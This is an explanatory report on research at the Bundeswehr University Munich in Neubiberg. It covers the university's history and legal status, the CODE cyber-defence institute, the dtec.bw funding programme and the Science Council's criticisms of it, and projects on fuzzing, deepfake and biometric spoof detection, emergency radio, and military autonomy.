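# Military AI and cyber research at the Bundeswehr University Munich in Neubiberg

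## Neubiberg, its military university and the bodies that do the research

Neubiberg is a municipality on the south-eastern edge of Munich and the seat of the Bundeswehr University Munich (Universität der Bundeswehr München), one of two universities of the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr. Future officers take civilian degrees there. The university's researchers work on computer network defence, artificial intelligence (AI) and self-driving vehicles, often with the Bundeswehr as the intended user. Several of its scholars also take part in the German debate over how far armed forces should rely on AI.

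### The town and the airfield

The town dates from 1912 and had 14,351 inhabitants at the end of 2025. It consists mostly of detached and semi-detached houses with gardens. The chipmaker Infineon has its headquarters at the western end. The campus lies between Neubiberg proper and the village of Unterbiberg and covers about 140 hectares, equal to roughly a quarter of the municipality.

The site is large because it began as an air base, which the Luftwaffe used under the Nazi regime and the US Air Force used after the Second World War. The Bundeswehr took it over in 1958 and moved its air force officer school there, according to the factsheet of the Universität der Bundeswehr München (2025). The university came out of a reform of officer training. Helmut Schmidt, then defence minister and later chancellor, wanted officers to have a full civilian education, both to raise their qualifications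 and to make the career more attractive. A commission proposed two colleges inside the armed forces, and the federal government founded both on 1 October 1973, one in Neubiberg and one in Hamburg. The officer school later moved to Fürstenfeldbruck, west of Munich. Much of the old airfield is now a conservation and leisure area, though researchers still test vehicles on former runways.

The campus remains a military security area, and visitors need authorisation to pass the main guardhouse on its northern side. The Staatliches Bauamt Freising, the state building office in charge of the site, counted 111 buildings in its *Staedtebauliches Entwicklungskonzept* (2026), including a fire station, a kindergarten and a church. The office called the building stock outdated, since parts of it date from the air base and the university's first years. In April 2026 it signed a contract with the planning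 firm AS+P Albert Speer + Partner for a master plan to guide the site's development over the coming decades without interrupting research or teaching.

### A federal agency with academic freedom

Germany's states are normally responsible for higher education. The two Bundeswehr universities are the exception. The federal government runs them, and their host states recognise their degrees. The *Stellungnahme zum Zentrum für Digitalisierungs- und Technologieforschung der Bundeswehr (dtec.bw)* (2023) gives the clearest account of what this means in law. It was issued by the Wissenschaftsrat (Science Council), which advises the federal and state governments on research.

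The university governs itself on academic matters. Its organisation follows the guarantee of academic freedom in Article 5 of the German constitution, and it is free in research and teaching. It awards doctorates and the habilitation, the further qualification that traditionally leads to a German professorship. The Bavarian authorities and the defence ministry supervise its academic work only to check that it is lawful. They can object to a decision that breaks the law, but have no general right to replace a lawful one because they disagree with it.

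In all other matters, the university is an agency of the defence ministry. It has no legal personality and acts in law as part of the Federal Republic, so it cannot own a building or enter a contract in its own right, as a company or an ordinary state university can. Budgets and procurement run through official channels.

A professor in Neubiberg can therefore choose a research question, publish an unwelcome answer and criticise government policy with the same constitutional protection as a colleague at a civilian university. Protection from financial influence is weaker. The ministry cannot dictate findings, but it shapes what people in Neubiberg study by deciding which programmes, posts and buildings to fund.

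### Who studies and works there

In May 2025 the Universität der Bundeswehr München counted 2,732 military students, about a fifth of them women, though its separate figures for men and women add up to nine fewer. It also listed 328 civilian students, 53 foreign officers and 311 people in continuing education. Civilians have been able to study there since 2003, and they come through partner organisations such as companies and federal agencies. The academic year has three terms instead of the usual two, classes are small, and students can earn a master's degree in four years.

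Most subjects at the university are common elsewhere, including computer science, aerospace engineering, psychology, education and business. Its more unusual degrees include a bachelor's in defence engineering and a master's in intelligence and security studies for current and future staff of the German intelligence services and members of the Bundeswehr.

The Universität der Bundeswehr München has 1,985 staff, according to *Der neue Wehrdienst* (2026), an issue of its magazine that relies on a November 2025 factsheet. They include 206 professors, 946 other academic staff, 677 people who work outside research and teaching, and 156 soldiers with permanent posts on the campus. The May 2025 factsheet has the same four figures, so the count may be somewhat older than November. Soldiers make up most of the student body but only a small part of the staff, and the professors are civilians.

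Much of the security research takes place in institutes that span several faculties. The Center for Intelligence and Security Studies works on subjects including the forecasting of security events and the law of cyber warfare. The Military Aviation Research Center contributes to the Future Combat Air System, a European project for a new generation of military aircraft. The university also has an Institute for Autonomous Driving. CODE is the university's most important body for cyber defence.

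### CODE

CODE (Forschungsinstitut CODE) is the university's research institute for cyber defence and smart data. It started in 2013 as a research centre that brought the university's own experts together with public authorities and industry. The defence ministry announced a major expansion in 2016 as part of Germany's cyber security strategy, and the enlarged institute opened in July 2017 with 11 new senior research posts and funding in the tens of millions, according to Ingham's *Cracking the CODE*, which draws on an interview with Gabi Dreo Rodosek, the director at the time. The publicity drew more attacks on the centre's systems, which rose sixfold within a month of the announcement. Dreo Rodosek's team had set up honeypots, decoy servers that look important to an intruder, and used them to watch how the methods of attack changed.

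The institute of 2017 had five areas of research, including the security of connected cars and planes, digital hospitals, and critical infrastructure such as power supply and banking. Research Institute CODE's *About us* now gives three:

- Cyber defence is the protection of networks, software and data. It includes spotting intruders, testing systems for weaknesses and securing digital identities.
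- Smart data covers the collection and analysis of large amounts of data, so that people can draw usable information from them.
- Quantum technology joined the list in 2021. The institute has direct access to quantum computers, machines that calculate with the states of quantum systems, and it also works on encryption that such machines could not break.

The institute began offering a master's degree in cyber security in 2018, passed 100 employees in 2020 and had 157 in 2025.

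CODE belongs to the university, so its researchers have academic freedom. But the ministry set it up, according to the Science Council, to gain expertise in cyber defence and IT security for the ministry's own area of responsibility. *Jahresbericht 2025*, Forschungsinstitut CODE's annual report, describes close links with the Cyber and Information Domain Service (CIR), the branch of the Bundeswehr that operates and defends military networks and ranks alongside the army, navy and air force. The institute advises decision-makers in the Bundeswehr and in politics. It also trains soldiers and members of the cyber reserve, who are reservists with IT skills, on a cyber range, a closed network where trainees can fight off simulated attacks without endangering real systems. In 2025 it hosted several exercises, including one for the reserve called Cyber Phoenix.

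The people who may one day use CODE's research are often in the building. This helps applied work, since researchers learn early what a military network needs. It also means that CODE is not a detached observer of the Bundeswehr's cyber policy, and its account of its own usefulness deserves the same caution as any self-description.

### Where CODE works, and what became of the ZITiS plan

CODE is an institute of the university in Neubiberg, but some listings give it a street address in Munich, probably because it ran short of space on campus. Research Institute CODE says it rented additional offices close to the campus when it grew in 2017, and an office a short way from the campus can lie within Munich's city limits. Part of its staff probably works off campus.

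The rented offices were meant to be temporary. Planning began in 2018 for a campus building with a total area of 40,000 square metres, intended for both CODE and ZITiS, the Central Office for Information Technology in the Security Sector. The interior ministry created ZITiS in April 2017 to develop digital tools for Germany's security authorities. Its fields include digital forensics, telecommunications surveillance and cryptanalysis (breaking encryption). It has no powers to investigate or intervene itself.

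The case for sharing the campus was practical, since ZITiS expected close cooperation with the university and both sides could use the same high-performance computers and laboratories. IMI (2017), a group critical of militarisation, saw the plan as binding science and the security authorities together on a military campus. ZITiS's critics objected to the daily contact between university researchers and people who build surveillance tools, which ZITiS counted as a benefit.

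Nobody has yet moved into the disputed building, and its opening has been delayed repeatedly. In 2017 Ingham reported that CODE's building would open in 2021, while IMI gave 2022 for the new premises that ZITiS was to share. The target later became 2023, and ZITiS then wrote of "the mid-2020s" on a page that was still online in September 2025. Meanwhile, the agency outgrew its headquarters on Zamdorfer Straße in eastern Munich, rented more offices in the city in 2021 and took a technical building in Dachau, north-west of Munich, in 2022.

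The best clue to how far the project had got is a job advertisement that was online in March 2025, Staatliches Bauamt Freising's *Bauingenieur (m/w/d) od. Architekt (m/w/d) im Fachbereich Hochbau*. The building office sought an engineer or architect for a large and complex research and teaching building on the campus, with a focus on cyber security. The successful applicant would supervise the general planner through phases 1 to 9 of the official fee scale for architects, from establishing basic requirements to the work that follows completion. That may be standard wording, but it suggests that most of the project was still to come. The description fits CODE's building, though it is less certain whether ZITiS still has a place in it.

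In April 2026, Bayern Innovativ's directory entry *ZITIS* still listed the agency on Zamdorfer Straße. It is likely that ZITiS has not moved to Neubiberg and that the plan is badly late, though there appears to be no public announcement cancelling it. Older descriptions of the campus as a joint home for military and civilian cyber agencies describe what was planned.

### dtec.bw, digital sovereignty and dual use

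The Center for Digitalization and Technology Research of the Bundeswehr (dtec.bw) is a funding programme that paid for many of the AI and autonomy projects in Neubiberg. The defence ministry and the two Bundeswehr universities, in Munich and Hamburg, set it up on 11 August 2020 with money from the federal Covid-19 recovery package, and the universities run it jointly. Despite its name, it is more a framework for their projects than an institution. It is separate from the ministry's departmental research, which a ministry commissions or carries out to meet its own needs, because academics at the two universities selected the dtec.bw projects and are responsible for them. dtec.bw (2026) described its September 2026 conference on the Neubiberg campus as the close of the funding period.

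Besides helping the economy, the programme was meant to strengthen Germany's digital sovereignty, meaning its ability to build and run key digital technology without depending on foreign suppliers. The Science Council recorded its aim as making technologies relevant to security and defence available in Germany and reducing dependence on suppliers outside Europe, which suggests that suppliers elsewhere in Europe would be acceptable. The ministry pursues the same goal through two other bodies. The Cyberagentur funds long-term, high-risk research but does none itself, and the Cyber Innovation Hub connects the Bundeswehr with start-ups.

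Much of the work in Neubiberg is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Cyber defence is the clearest example, since software that detects an intruder in a hospital's network can do the same in a barracks. The university also has a recent agreement with the Bundeswehr's planning office, which works out what capabilities the armed forces will need. According to CPM Defence Network's *Universität der Bundeswehr und das Planungsamt der Bundeswehr* (2026), published on 30 November from the university's own announcement, the agreement centres on research with civilian and military potential. The shared subjects include AI, cyber security, wargaming and uncrewed systems. A board of senior people from both sides will steer the work, and the university will help with scientific questions as far as its capacity allows.

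One joint project has already produced a prototype data collector that technicians can fit to vehicles in the Bundeswehr's fleet. It records what the vehicles' sensors pick up as they drive, and engineers can use the recordings to train AI to drive without a human at the wheel. The technology is dual-use, since the same recordings could in principle help to train a civilian delivery van, but its first customer is plainly military. The agreement's declared aim is to strengthen the Bundeswehr's ability to defend the country, and the university's Institute for Autonomous Driving is working with the planning office to bring the technology to the troops step by step.

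## Cyber defence and AI research at CODE

CODE argues that the armed forces need researchers who know military systems, can work in a secure setting and still publish openly. RI CODE's *Annual Report 2025* calls the institute's position unique because of its close ties with the Cyber and Information Domain Service and its protected surroundings. The Science Council had accepted much of this argument in 2023. It described both Bundeswehr universities as especially secure research sites with direct access to the armed forces, and thought this favoured highly sensitive work.

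Much of the research is nevertheless open. The two universities told the Council that none of their 68 dtec.bw projects counted as a secret military project, and CODE's members produced 104 publications in 2025. Close ties to the military probably matter most when researchers need military equipment or standards to study. One CODE team, for example, studies Link 16, a NATO standard that military units use to exchange positions and orders. The team's software intercepts messages between two simulated units, alters them down to single bits and corrects the checksums so that the messages still look valid. Engineers can use the software to see how a real system would handle corrupted data sent by an enemy. Airbus Defence and Space paid for the project and hosted the tests.

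CODE had 157 staff in 2025, of whom 107 were researchers below the rank of professor. The institute worked on or won 48 externally funded projects worth 29.6 million euros.

| Funder | Million euros | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government, apart from dtec.bw | 16.2 | 29 |
| dtec.bw, apart from the MuQuaNet project | 7.5 | 5 |
| European Union | 3.7 | 8 |
| German Research Foundation (DFG) | 1.0 | 3 |
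| Industry and the state of Bavaria | 1.2 | 3 |

The total includes newly won projects, so it probably represents the full value of grants rather than one year's spending. About four-fifths came from the federal government, counting dtec.bw, whose money passes through the defence ministry's budget. Very little came from the DFG, which funds academic research on the advice of other academics. CODE depends mainly on government money, and its choice of projects reflects the government's interest in usable results.

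### Finding out where fuzzers get stuck

Intruders usually need a flaw in software to get in. One of the cheapest ways to find such flaws first is to use a fuzzer, a program that feeds other software random inputs and watches for crashes. Most modern fuzzers are coverage-guided: when an input reaches a part of the program that earlier inputs missed, the fuzzer keeps it and tries variations on it. Such fuzzers have found bugs in web browsers, databases and operating systems. But on any program of reasonable size, they eventually stop reaching new code and miss any bugs in the parts they haven't reached.

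Sarafov, Markvica and Brunthaler present a method for finding out what stops fuzzers in *TEPHRA* (2025). They examined more than 50 open-source projects and sorted the obstacles they found into 14 categories. They define an obstacle as a set of conditions that none of the fuzzer's inputs has yet satisfied. Their software generates small test programs in C or C++, each with exactly one obstacle and a deliberate crash behind it. The programs have no other bugs, so a crash means that the fuzzer got past the obstacle.

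One of their examples requires four numbers, each matching a particular value between 0 and 65,535. The chance of guessing all four at once is about one in 18 quintillion. The task is far easier for a coverage-guided fuzzer, because it can detect that the first number is right, keep it and move on to the second. If it changes only the relevant part of the input, it needs about 65,000 guesses for each number, which a computer can make quickly.

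Luck plays a large part in fuzzing, so the researchers run every fuzzer at least 60 times on each test program, with a time limit on each run. They count an obstacle as reliably passed only if the fuzzer succeeds in more than half of the runs. They also record how long the fuzzer takes, and they gradually raise the difficulty of the obstacles to find the point at which it fails.

Sarafov and colleagues ran 31 fuzzers against 26 obstacles (21 according to CODE's annual report), which took 37.4 years of processor time. Every fuzzer struggled with some obstacles, notably conditions on decimal numbers and strings of text. Signed integers, which can be negative, caused more trouble than unsigned ones. Some fuzzers handled 32-bit and 64-bit numbers well but did badly with 8-bit and 16-bit ones, even though these have far fewer possible values. Their designers had tuned them too closely to the larger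 sizes. The tests also exposed bugs in the fuzzers themselves, including the widely used AFL++.

The same kind of obstacle occurs in ImageMagick, a popular image-processing package that the public testing service OSS-Fuzz tests continuously. None of the service's fuzzers can get past two nested comparisons of decimal numbers in the package's code.

The test programs are deliberately easy for fuzzers, since every bit of progress leads towards the crash. A fuzzer that fails on them is unlikely to overcome the same obstacle in a large program, and one that succeeds may still fail there. The C and C++ version covers only five of the 14 categories and leaves out random numbers, timing and programs that do several things at once. Within those limits, this is probably the best-documented result among CODE's recent projects. The code and data are public, and the paper won a distinguished paper award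 at a leading software engineering conference in November 2025.

### Fake images, fake faces and personal profiles

SynData deals with AI-generated images, which people use for fraud and disinformation. Its two teams work against each other, so each improvement by one gives the other a harder test. One team trains detectors on real and generated pictures to pick up the small traces that image generators leave in the pixels. The other looks for slight changes to generated pictures that make the detectors miss them. RI CODE reports significantly better detection in some cases, but gives no error rates.

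Fakes can also be physical. Someone can hold a silicone mask up to a face scanner, or put a thin latex print over a fingertip, without knowing how the system works. CODE's Biometrics and Machine Learning Lab tests whether multimodal language models, which process images as well as text, can spot such attacks on face recognition. Detectors are usually programs trained specifically for this task. The lab instead used general models (Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Mistral's Pixtral), gave them few or no examples, and tried different instructions on four standard collections of genuine and fake faces.

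Error rates were below 5% on the first benchmark but reached 23% elsewhere, and some kinds of attack were much harder to detect than others. A 23% error rate would be far too high at a border gate, whether the system let impostors through or stopped honest travellers. The rate below 5% is still striking for models with no training for the task, and the lab now plans to train them for it.

The lab also works on protecting iris data, since people can change a stolen password but not their iris. It combines the iris scan with a key, so that the same eye yields a different stored template for each key. If a template leaks, the operator changes the key. This only helps if nobody can match the old template with the new one, and in preliminary experiments the protection held steady for at least 200 keys.

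ADRIAN, a dtec.bw project, starts from the observation that social network users have seven or eight profiles on average. Each profile may reveal little, but a holiday photo on one and a home district on another can help a burglar work out when a home is empty. The software gathers public information from a person's profiles and merges it into a single consistent picture, which the researchers call a digital twin. It then estimates the risk of identity theft and of spear-phishing, in which a fraudster uses personal details to write a convincing message to a particular person.

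The researchers make these estimates by combining machine learning with information theory, the mathematics of how much a piece of data reduces uncertainty. The scores indicate how attractive someone is as a target and how easily an attacker could tailor a message to them. The researchers want to warn people while they can still change what they share. More recently, the team has begun generating digital twins of people who do not exist, partly to learn how to tell invented profiles from real ones.

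### The dual-use objection

Some of this work would be useful to the people it is meant to stop. A forger could use a method for hiding generated images from detectors. Software that links a person's profiles and scores how easy they are to deceive could help a phishing gang, or a security agency keeping files on people. The latter use is plausible because the data science group behind ADRIAN works with military and police partners and lists detecting threats to protected sites as one use for social media analysis. The group also took part in VIKING, a joint project on AI that sorts police texts, though much of that work focused on making the models' decisions explainable and on finding and reducing bias.

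The researchers reply that a defence can only be judged once someone has tried to defeat it. SynData uses its evasion methods to test detectors, and ADRIAN's team takes the attacker's view to warn the target.

CODE's results support the general point. The TEPHRA team found weaknesses in widely used fuzzers by deliberately building obstacles. If the biometrics lab had stopped after its first benchmark, it would have reported an error rate below 5% and missed the attacks that fooled the models far more often. But evidence is lacking that SynData's evasion work helps detectors more than it could help forgers. The most useful figures would be the detectors' error rates before and after training against the new methods, and their results on fakes made with methods that were not in their training.

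The reply works less well for ADRIAN. A risk score can protect a person who sees their own, but someone else could use a collection of scores as a list of easy targets. Testing cannot settle who may run the software or on whose data. Invented twins would reduce the problem if researchers could use them instead of real people's profiles, but a tool that warns real users still needs their data.

As part of Germany's National Cybersecurity Coordination Centre, CODE spent 30 months asking universities, research institutes and companies about research needs in defence. They overwhelmingly said that a sharp line between civilian and military cyber security no longer made sense and could even be a hindrance. Their answers are a good reason to expect dual-use work to continue, but a poor guide to whether it is safe, because many of these organisations would do the work or sell the results, and RI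 CODE does not list ordinary users of social networks among the groups it consulted.

### Emergency radio in Neuhaus

The dtec.bw project ROLORAN has openly combined civilian and military aims since it began in 2021. It studies LoRa, a radio technology that sends small amounts of data over long distances on very little power. Its researchers have looked at how to locate and jam LoRa devices, and they have built prototypes that could monitor an area or show commanders where their own troops are. They have also set up a flood-warning network with the Bavarian district of Bad Kissingen.

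The largest trial is in Neuhaus, a municipality in southern Austria near the Slovenian border. In the summer of 2023, heavy rain and landslides destroyed roads and bridges there. Telephone lines were down and mobile coverage was poor, so rescuers could not find out who needed help most urgently. Contacts in the Austrian army, which had helped in the crisis, put the municipality in touch with CODE.

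The result is MERLIN, a text-messaging system that needs neither the power grid nor the mobile network. It went into long-term testing in September 2025:

- Ten converted telephone booths, each with a keyboard and a low-power screen, pass messages from one to the next across the whole municipality. They run on solar power, and their batteries can last several weeks without much sun.
- Households and emergency crews can use portable devices the size of a smartphone, which run for about two weeks on an ordinary power bank and can extend the network's range.
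- The municipality's crisis team reads and answers the messages in a program that works much like email and also shows whether each part of the network is functioning.

Regular exercises began in October 2025, and CODE has released the system as open source. RI CODE reports positive feedback from everyone at the public presentations, but this is little evidence of how well the radio works. It has not given figures for how many messages get through in a storm, or how quickly.

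Wolfgang Hommel, whose group runs the trial, expects its lessons to help the German armed forces. This seems plausible, since soldiers also need to send short messages where the network is down. But nobody was trying to jam the radios in Neuhaus, so the trial tests endurance and ease of use much better than resistance to attack.

### The Science Council's verdicts on the cyber projects

The Science Council's reviewers visited Munich at the end of 2022, when some dtec.bw projects had barely started, so they judged plans and interim results. They rated ROLORAN positively overall. They found that its scientific gain was limited to the practical use of LoRa networks, but that civilian and military partners were very interested in it. The trial in Neuhaus fits that judgement, since LoRa already existed and CODE has added a working system that a small municipality wanted. A study of the system's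 performance over several winters could still add to the science.

The Science Council was much more critical of MuQuaNet, a project to build a network in the Munich area that even a quantum computer could not break into. A powerful quantum computer could defeat nearly all current methods of exchanging encryption keys over open networks. MuQuaNet was to compare two remedies: quantum encryption, which uses the laws of physics to protect keys, and post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but relies on mathematical problems that should be hard even for quantum computers. The Council considered the subject highly relevant but the research questions vague, so it rated the chances of success as low. It suggested trying the methods over satellite links with SeRANIS, the university's small-satellite project.

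MuQuaNet continued after the criticism. In 2025, CODE still listed it as a project with four participating professors, and Hommel's group was still working on networks that distribute keys by quantum methods. This does not show whether the project's questions had become more precise. CODE has also joined PiQASO, an EU-funded project with a more concrete goal that started in January 2025. It is meant to offer post-quantum encryption as an online service that companies can add to their existing systems.

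The reviewers were more positive about Voice of Wisdom, which aims to stop attacks that work by tricking people. Its researchers analyse behaviour and physical reactions for signs that somebody is at risk, for instance while reading a fraudulent message. The system could then warn the person or step in automatically. The Science Council considered the project's earlier work promising and the project highly relevant to society, business and the military. However, an employer who installed such a system would be collecting data on how staff behave and how their bodies react, so the objection to ADRIAN would apply at least as strongly.

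The Council praised the cyber projects as a group for their links with leading companies but found their links with other universities and research institutes weaker. PiQASO also has more industrial partners than academic ones, with 23 and two respectively.

### The AI competence centre and the new degree option

AI researchers in Neubiberg work in several departments. The university is bringing them together in an Artificial Intelligence Competence Center, which was still a plan in July 2025 and which CODE's directors have since described as taking shape. The center is meant to provide a common core of technical knowledge for many fields of application.

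Since January 2026, students in the computer science master's programme have been able to specialise in AI, concentrating either on the technology or on its uses. The option draws on more than 50 courses, most of them taught by CODE members. The Bundeswehr will probably gain more from this than CODE's own laboratories. The two universities told the Science Council that they can hardly recruit researchers from among their military students, who normally return to service after graduating. The Bundeswehr therefore gets officers who can judge the AI systems that suppliers offer.

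CODE has also begun to add researchers who work on autonomous vehicles. Vladislav Nenchev, who spent eight years at BMW before he became a professor in Neubiberg, joined as an associated member in 2025. That July he presented Mo-Pro at the institute's annual conference as one of seven finalists, from 38 entries, in an innovation competition that CODE runs with the defence ministry. According to FI CODE's *Jahrestagungen*, Mo-Pro monitors the navigation of autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft while they are moving. The software aborts the mission if a vehicle goes outside set limits for stability and safety.

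## The AI and autonomy projects, and the dispute over what dtec.bw achieved

The university's larger autonomy projects are outside CODE. MissionLab deals with crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and MORE deals with ground vehicles. dtec.bw funded both through a programme that at first gave the two Bundeswehr universities more money than they could spend.

### The budget

The federal budget set aside 500 million euros for dtec.bw: 70 million in 2020, 100 million in each of the next two years, 110 million in 2023 and 120 million in 2024. Munich and Hamburg agreed to split the money equally. The government planned to add 100 million a year for 2025 and 2026 from NextGenerationEU, the EU's recovery fund, if the programme met measurable targets and passed an outside evaluation. Up to 200 million euros therefore depended on the Science Council's verdict in July 2023.

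These are planned sums. The universities told the Council that spending in 2020 and 2021 had stayed well below plan because they first had to hire staff, negotiate with partners and work through procurement law. Budget rules generally required them to use the money within the year and let them carry over only part of the rest, so they sometimes put dtec.bw purchases ahead of others. It is unclear how much of the 500 million they had spent by the end.

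Hamburg planned to pass 127.3 million euros, about half of its share, to outside partners. Munich planned to pass on 26 million, about a tenth of its share, and bought equipment for itself. In 2021 research infrastructure accounted for about 65% of Munich's dtec.bw budget and project staff for 21%. An understanding with the ministry limited staff to 30% of a project's total cost. Spending on equipment suits a stimulus programme because orders bring money to companies quickly, but it also left Munich with laboratories that need maintenance.

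### How Munich chose its 23 projects

The university chose its projects in two rounds in 2020. It first approached its research centres for space, vehicles, cyber defence and sensors, along with other groups that already worked with the Bundeswehr, and picked seven projects. In July it invited applications from all faculties. The deadline was 25 September, and the senate, the university's academic assembly, voted on 27 October.

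Senators marked the quality of each application in a secret ballot, from 1 (best) to 5. A second mark reflected the cost per participating professorship. The cheapest project got a 1, the most expensive a 5, and the others fell on a straight line between them:

- cost mark = 1 + 4 × (project's cost − lowest cost) ÷ (highest cost − lowest cost), with all costs per professorship
- overall mark = 0.75 × quality mark + 0.25 × cost mark

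In an invented example, one project has a quality mark of 1.6 but is the most expensive, so its overall mark is 0.75 × 1.6 + 0.25 × 5 = 2.45. A second project has a weaker quality mark of 2.4 but is the cheapest, so it gets 0.75 × 2.4 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.05 and ranks higher. Under this formula, the cheapest project could beat the most expensive one even with a quality mark up to 1.33 points worse.

The formula also favoured large teams. A six-million-euro project with three professorships would cost two million per professorship, and adding three more without raising the budget would halve that figure. The senate wanted projects that crossed faculty boundaries, and the Council later praised how well they combined disciplines. But the Council thought that a narrower focus and more weight on scientific criteria would have produced better research.

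Nobody from outside the university assessed the applications. Senators left the room when a project they had a stake in came up, but everyone who voted belonged to the university that would get the money. Competition was fairly mild. The university received 33 applications and ruled out nine that did not meet all the criteria. Sixteen projects won funding in the open round. If all 33 applications came from that round, two-thirds of the eligible ones succeeded, and if the 33 include the first round, nearly all of them did. The ministry then approved all 23 projects. The Council called the procedure satisfactory given the rush, though below normal scientific standards.

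### MissionLab and manned-unmanned teaming

A pilot flying a fighter jet cannot also steer several uncrewed aircraft by remote control. In manned-unmanned teaming, the jet's crew gives the uncrewed aircraft tasks instead. A pilot might tell one aircraft to search a valley for air defences and leave the route, height and camera settings to its software. Axel Schulte's group in Neubiberg studies how pilots can delegate in this way.

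The hard part is deciding how much control to give the software. A pilot who has to approve every turn will soon be overloaded, but with no approvals at all, the pilot may notice too late that the software has misinterpreted the task.

MissionLab lets researchers study such missions in simulators and flight tests. In a simulator, they can run the same mission with many pilots and stage failures that would be dangerous in the air. Flight tests can then show whether a method still works with real radio links and weather. The Council expected smooth cooperation between people and machines to matter more as AI takes over more mission tasks.

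The Council judged MissionLab favourably. It found that the project had made sensible purchases that would have been impossible on this scale without the stimulus money, and that its findings were valuable and directly transferable. The Council's main complaint was that the Bundeswehr, the intended customer, used the facility too little, and it recommended promoting MissionLab within the air force.

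### MORE and military driving

MORE (Munich Mobility Research Campus) aimed to turn the campus into a model town for sustainable and connected transport, and built a test track there. The Council found the track especially impressive but could not see what it offered beyond existing ones in Aachen and Hamburg. It also thought MORE's extensive investments lacked a clear direction and that the project had barely begun to consider self-driving vehicles for military use.

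dtec.bw's *Publikationen geförderter Projekte* lists ten selected publications from MORE's later work. Their subjects include brake dust, air quality in an underground railway, hydrogen combustion and charging points for electric cars. Only two of the papers are clearly about how a vehicle drives itself, and no title mentions a military use.

Those two do address problems that an army vehicle would also face. Beer, Luettel and Maehlisch work on localisation with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A vehicle can work out where it is by matching lidar readings against a map, which would help soldiers when an enemy jams satellite navigation. Emam and Gerdts use model predictive control to guide a car through city traffic. Such a controller predicts how the car would move over the next few seconds under different commands, chooses the best sequence and carries out only its first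 step. It then repeats the calculation with fresh data, so it can respond if another car brakes.

The university's Institute for Autonomous Driving has already built a prototype of its self-driving system, according to CPM Defence Network, and the data collector described earlier is meant to gather training data on a large scale. Such a system learns from examples, and driving on a muddy track without lane markings differs from driving on a city street. A single test vehicle will rarely encounter a flooded road or a convoy at night, but collectors on vehicles that the Bundeswehr already drives could record many more of these situations. The announcement gives no figures for how many vehicles will carry the device or how well the prototype drives.

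### KOIOS and the measurement of reliable AI

An army needs a way to test such a system under bad conditions before relying on it. KOIOS, a project that received money from the European Defence Fund, worked on this problem from December 2022 to November 2025. Its full title refers to secure, robust, frugal, resilient and explainable AI. A robust system keeps working when its input is noisy or misleading, a resilient one recovers from a failure, and a frugal one needs little data or computing power. An explainable system shows users why it reached a result.

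Universität der Bundeswehr München's *Einsatz von KI in Verteidigungs-Anwendungen* (2022) reports that Marko Hofmann and Günter Herrmann, who work on modelling and simulation, won the project with the research centre SMADH. They planned to develop a simulation framework, choose military use cases, define measures of quality and design experiments on a common protocol so that others could repeat them.

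The plan was to develop measures of frugality, robustness and resilience, but not of security or explainability, although both are in the project's title. The measures are probably the most useful part for a buyer. If two programs recognise vehicles equally well in clear weather but one fails in fog, both suppliers can call their product robust unless there is an agreed test.

### The case for dtec.bw and the Science Council's objections

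The universities and the ministry argued that dtec.bw had greatly strengthened staff and equipment, made the universities more visible as research partners and contributed to digital sovereignty. At the end of 2022, dtec.bw funded 258 researchers at Munich alone. The Council accepted much of this argument, finding that the programme had met its economic aim, that the new laboratories were a sound basis for further work, and that partners in business and the military valued the transfer of technology. It judged some projects innovative and of high scientific quality, including the satellite mission SeRANIS and RISK.twin, which builds digital models of critical infrastructure.

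Its criticism of the results was nevertheless severe. In most projects, it concluded, the scientific output was too low for the money and staff involved to satisfy a competitive review. The figures for Munich show how uneven the output was:

| Research area in Munich | Researchers, end of 2021 | Refereed journal articles | Refereed conference papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility, including MORE | 52 | 4 | 16 |
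| Space | 34 | 8 | 11 |
| Risk and infrastructure | 34 | 7 | 21 |
| Digital technologies and methods | 32 | 15 | 14 |
| Cyber security | 12 | 0 | 21 |
| Military aviation (MissionLab) | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Sensors | 5 | 0 | 0 |

These counts come from early in the programme, when many researchers had just started. The Council took that and the pandemic into account but still found the output too low. Mobility had the most researchers but only four journal articles. MissionLab had three articles with a team of eight.

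The Council also found that many projects had little to do with security or defence. It saw no direct connection in a Hamburg study of young people who find paid work through online platforms, and only a weak one in SPARTA, a Munich project that analysed Twitter posts about elections and violent unrest. This was partly because the ministry and the universities designed dtec.bw without the Bundeswehr. The original plan gave the armed forces two seats on the programme's advisory board, but with the ministry's approval these went to the heads of the patent office and the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment. The board had met only once by the time of the review.

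It is hard to answer both criticisms at once, because a project can serve the Bundeswehr well without adding much to science. The clearest case is GhostPlay, a Hamburg project that uses AI to improve air defence against threats such as drone swarms. Companies did most of the work, and the Council considered the scientific gain fairly small, but it called the project a very good example of technology transfer that the Bundeswehr wanted. RISK.twin did well on both counts, so the two aims are compatible, but a funding programme still has to decide which comes first. dtec.bw, which also had to stimulate the economy, never decided how to rank its aims.

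The Council and the two universities disagreed less about the size of the budget than about who should get the money. The Council considered 100 million euros a year too much for the universities' research potential. It supported an extension to 2026 with gradually falling funding, and only for good projects, even if there were fewer than the 40 that the EU plan required. The universities wanted permanent funding at a lower level. The Council also wanted to end the equal split between Munich and Hamburg, and suggested that the ministry might instead open a competition to all German universities and research institutes.

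The programme's press release (dtec.bw 2023) presented the evaluation as recognition and support, and left out the criticisms and the advice to reduce funding. It also reported that the Council wanted dtec.bw to intensify its research, but the evaluation had called for continued support for this field and left open whether dtec.bw was the best way to provide it.

So far, little evidence supports the universities' warning that easy money from dtec.bw could discourage researchers from competing for grants elsewhere. Munich's income from outside grants and contracts fell from 32.7 million euros in 2019 to 26.2 million in 2020, but dtec.bw only began in August 2020. This income partly recovered to 29 million euros in 2021, when income from the German Research Foundation was slightly higher than in 2019.

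### How the criticisms look in 2026

Some companies have formed around the research. The programme for the closing conference in September 2026 paired MuvOpt with MissionLab, Orbint with SeRANIS, and Scalable Propulsion with ELAPSED, a project on electric aircraft. dtec.bw did not label the companies spin-offs, but they appeared in sessions on technology transfer, and at least some probably came out of the projects. Their existence suggests that the work has commercial promise, but it does not address the complaint that the Bundeswehr used MissionLab too little.

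It is harder to judge whether the scientific output improved. dtec.bw counts more than 3,500 publications and contributions over four years at both universities, but that total includes television reports, interviews and trade fair appearances, so it cannot be compared with the table above.

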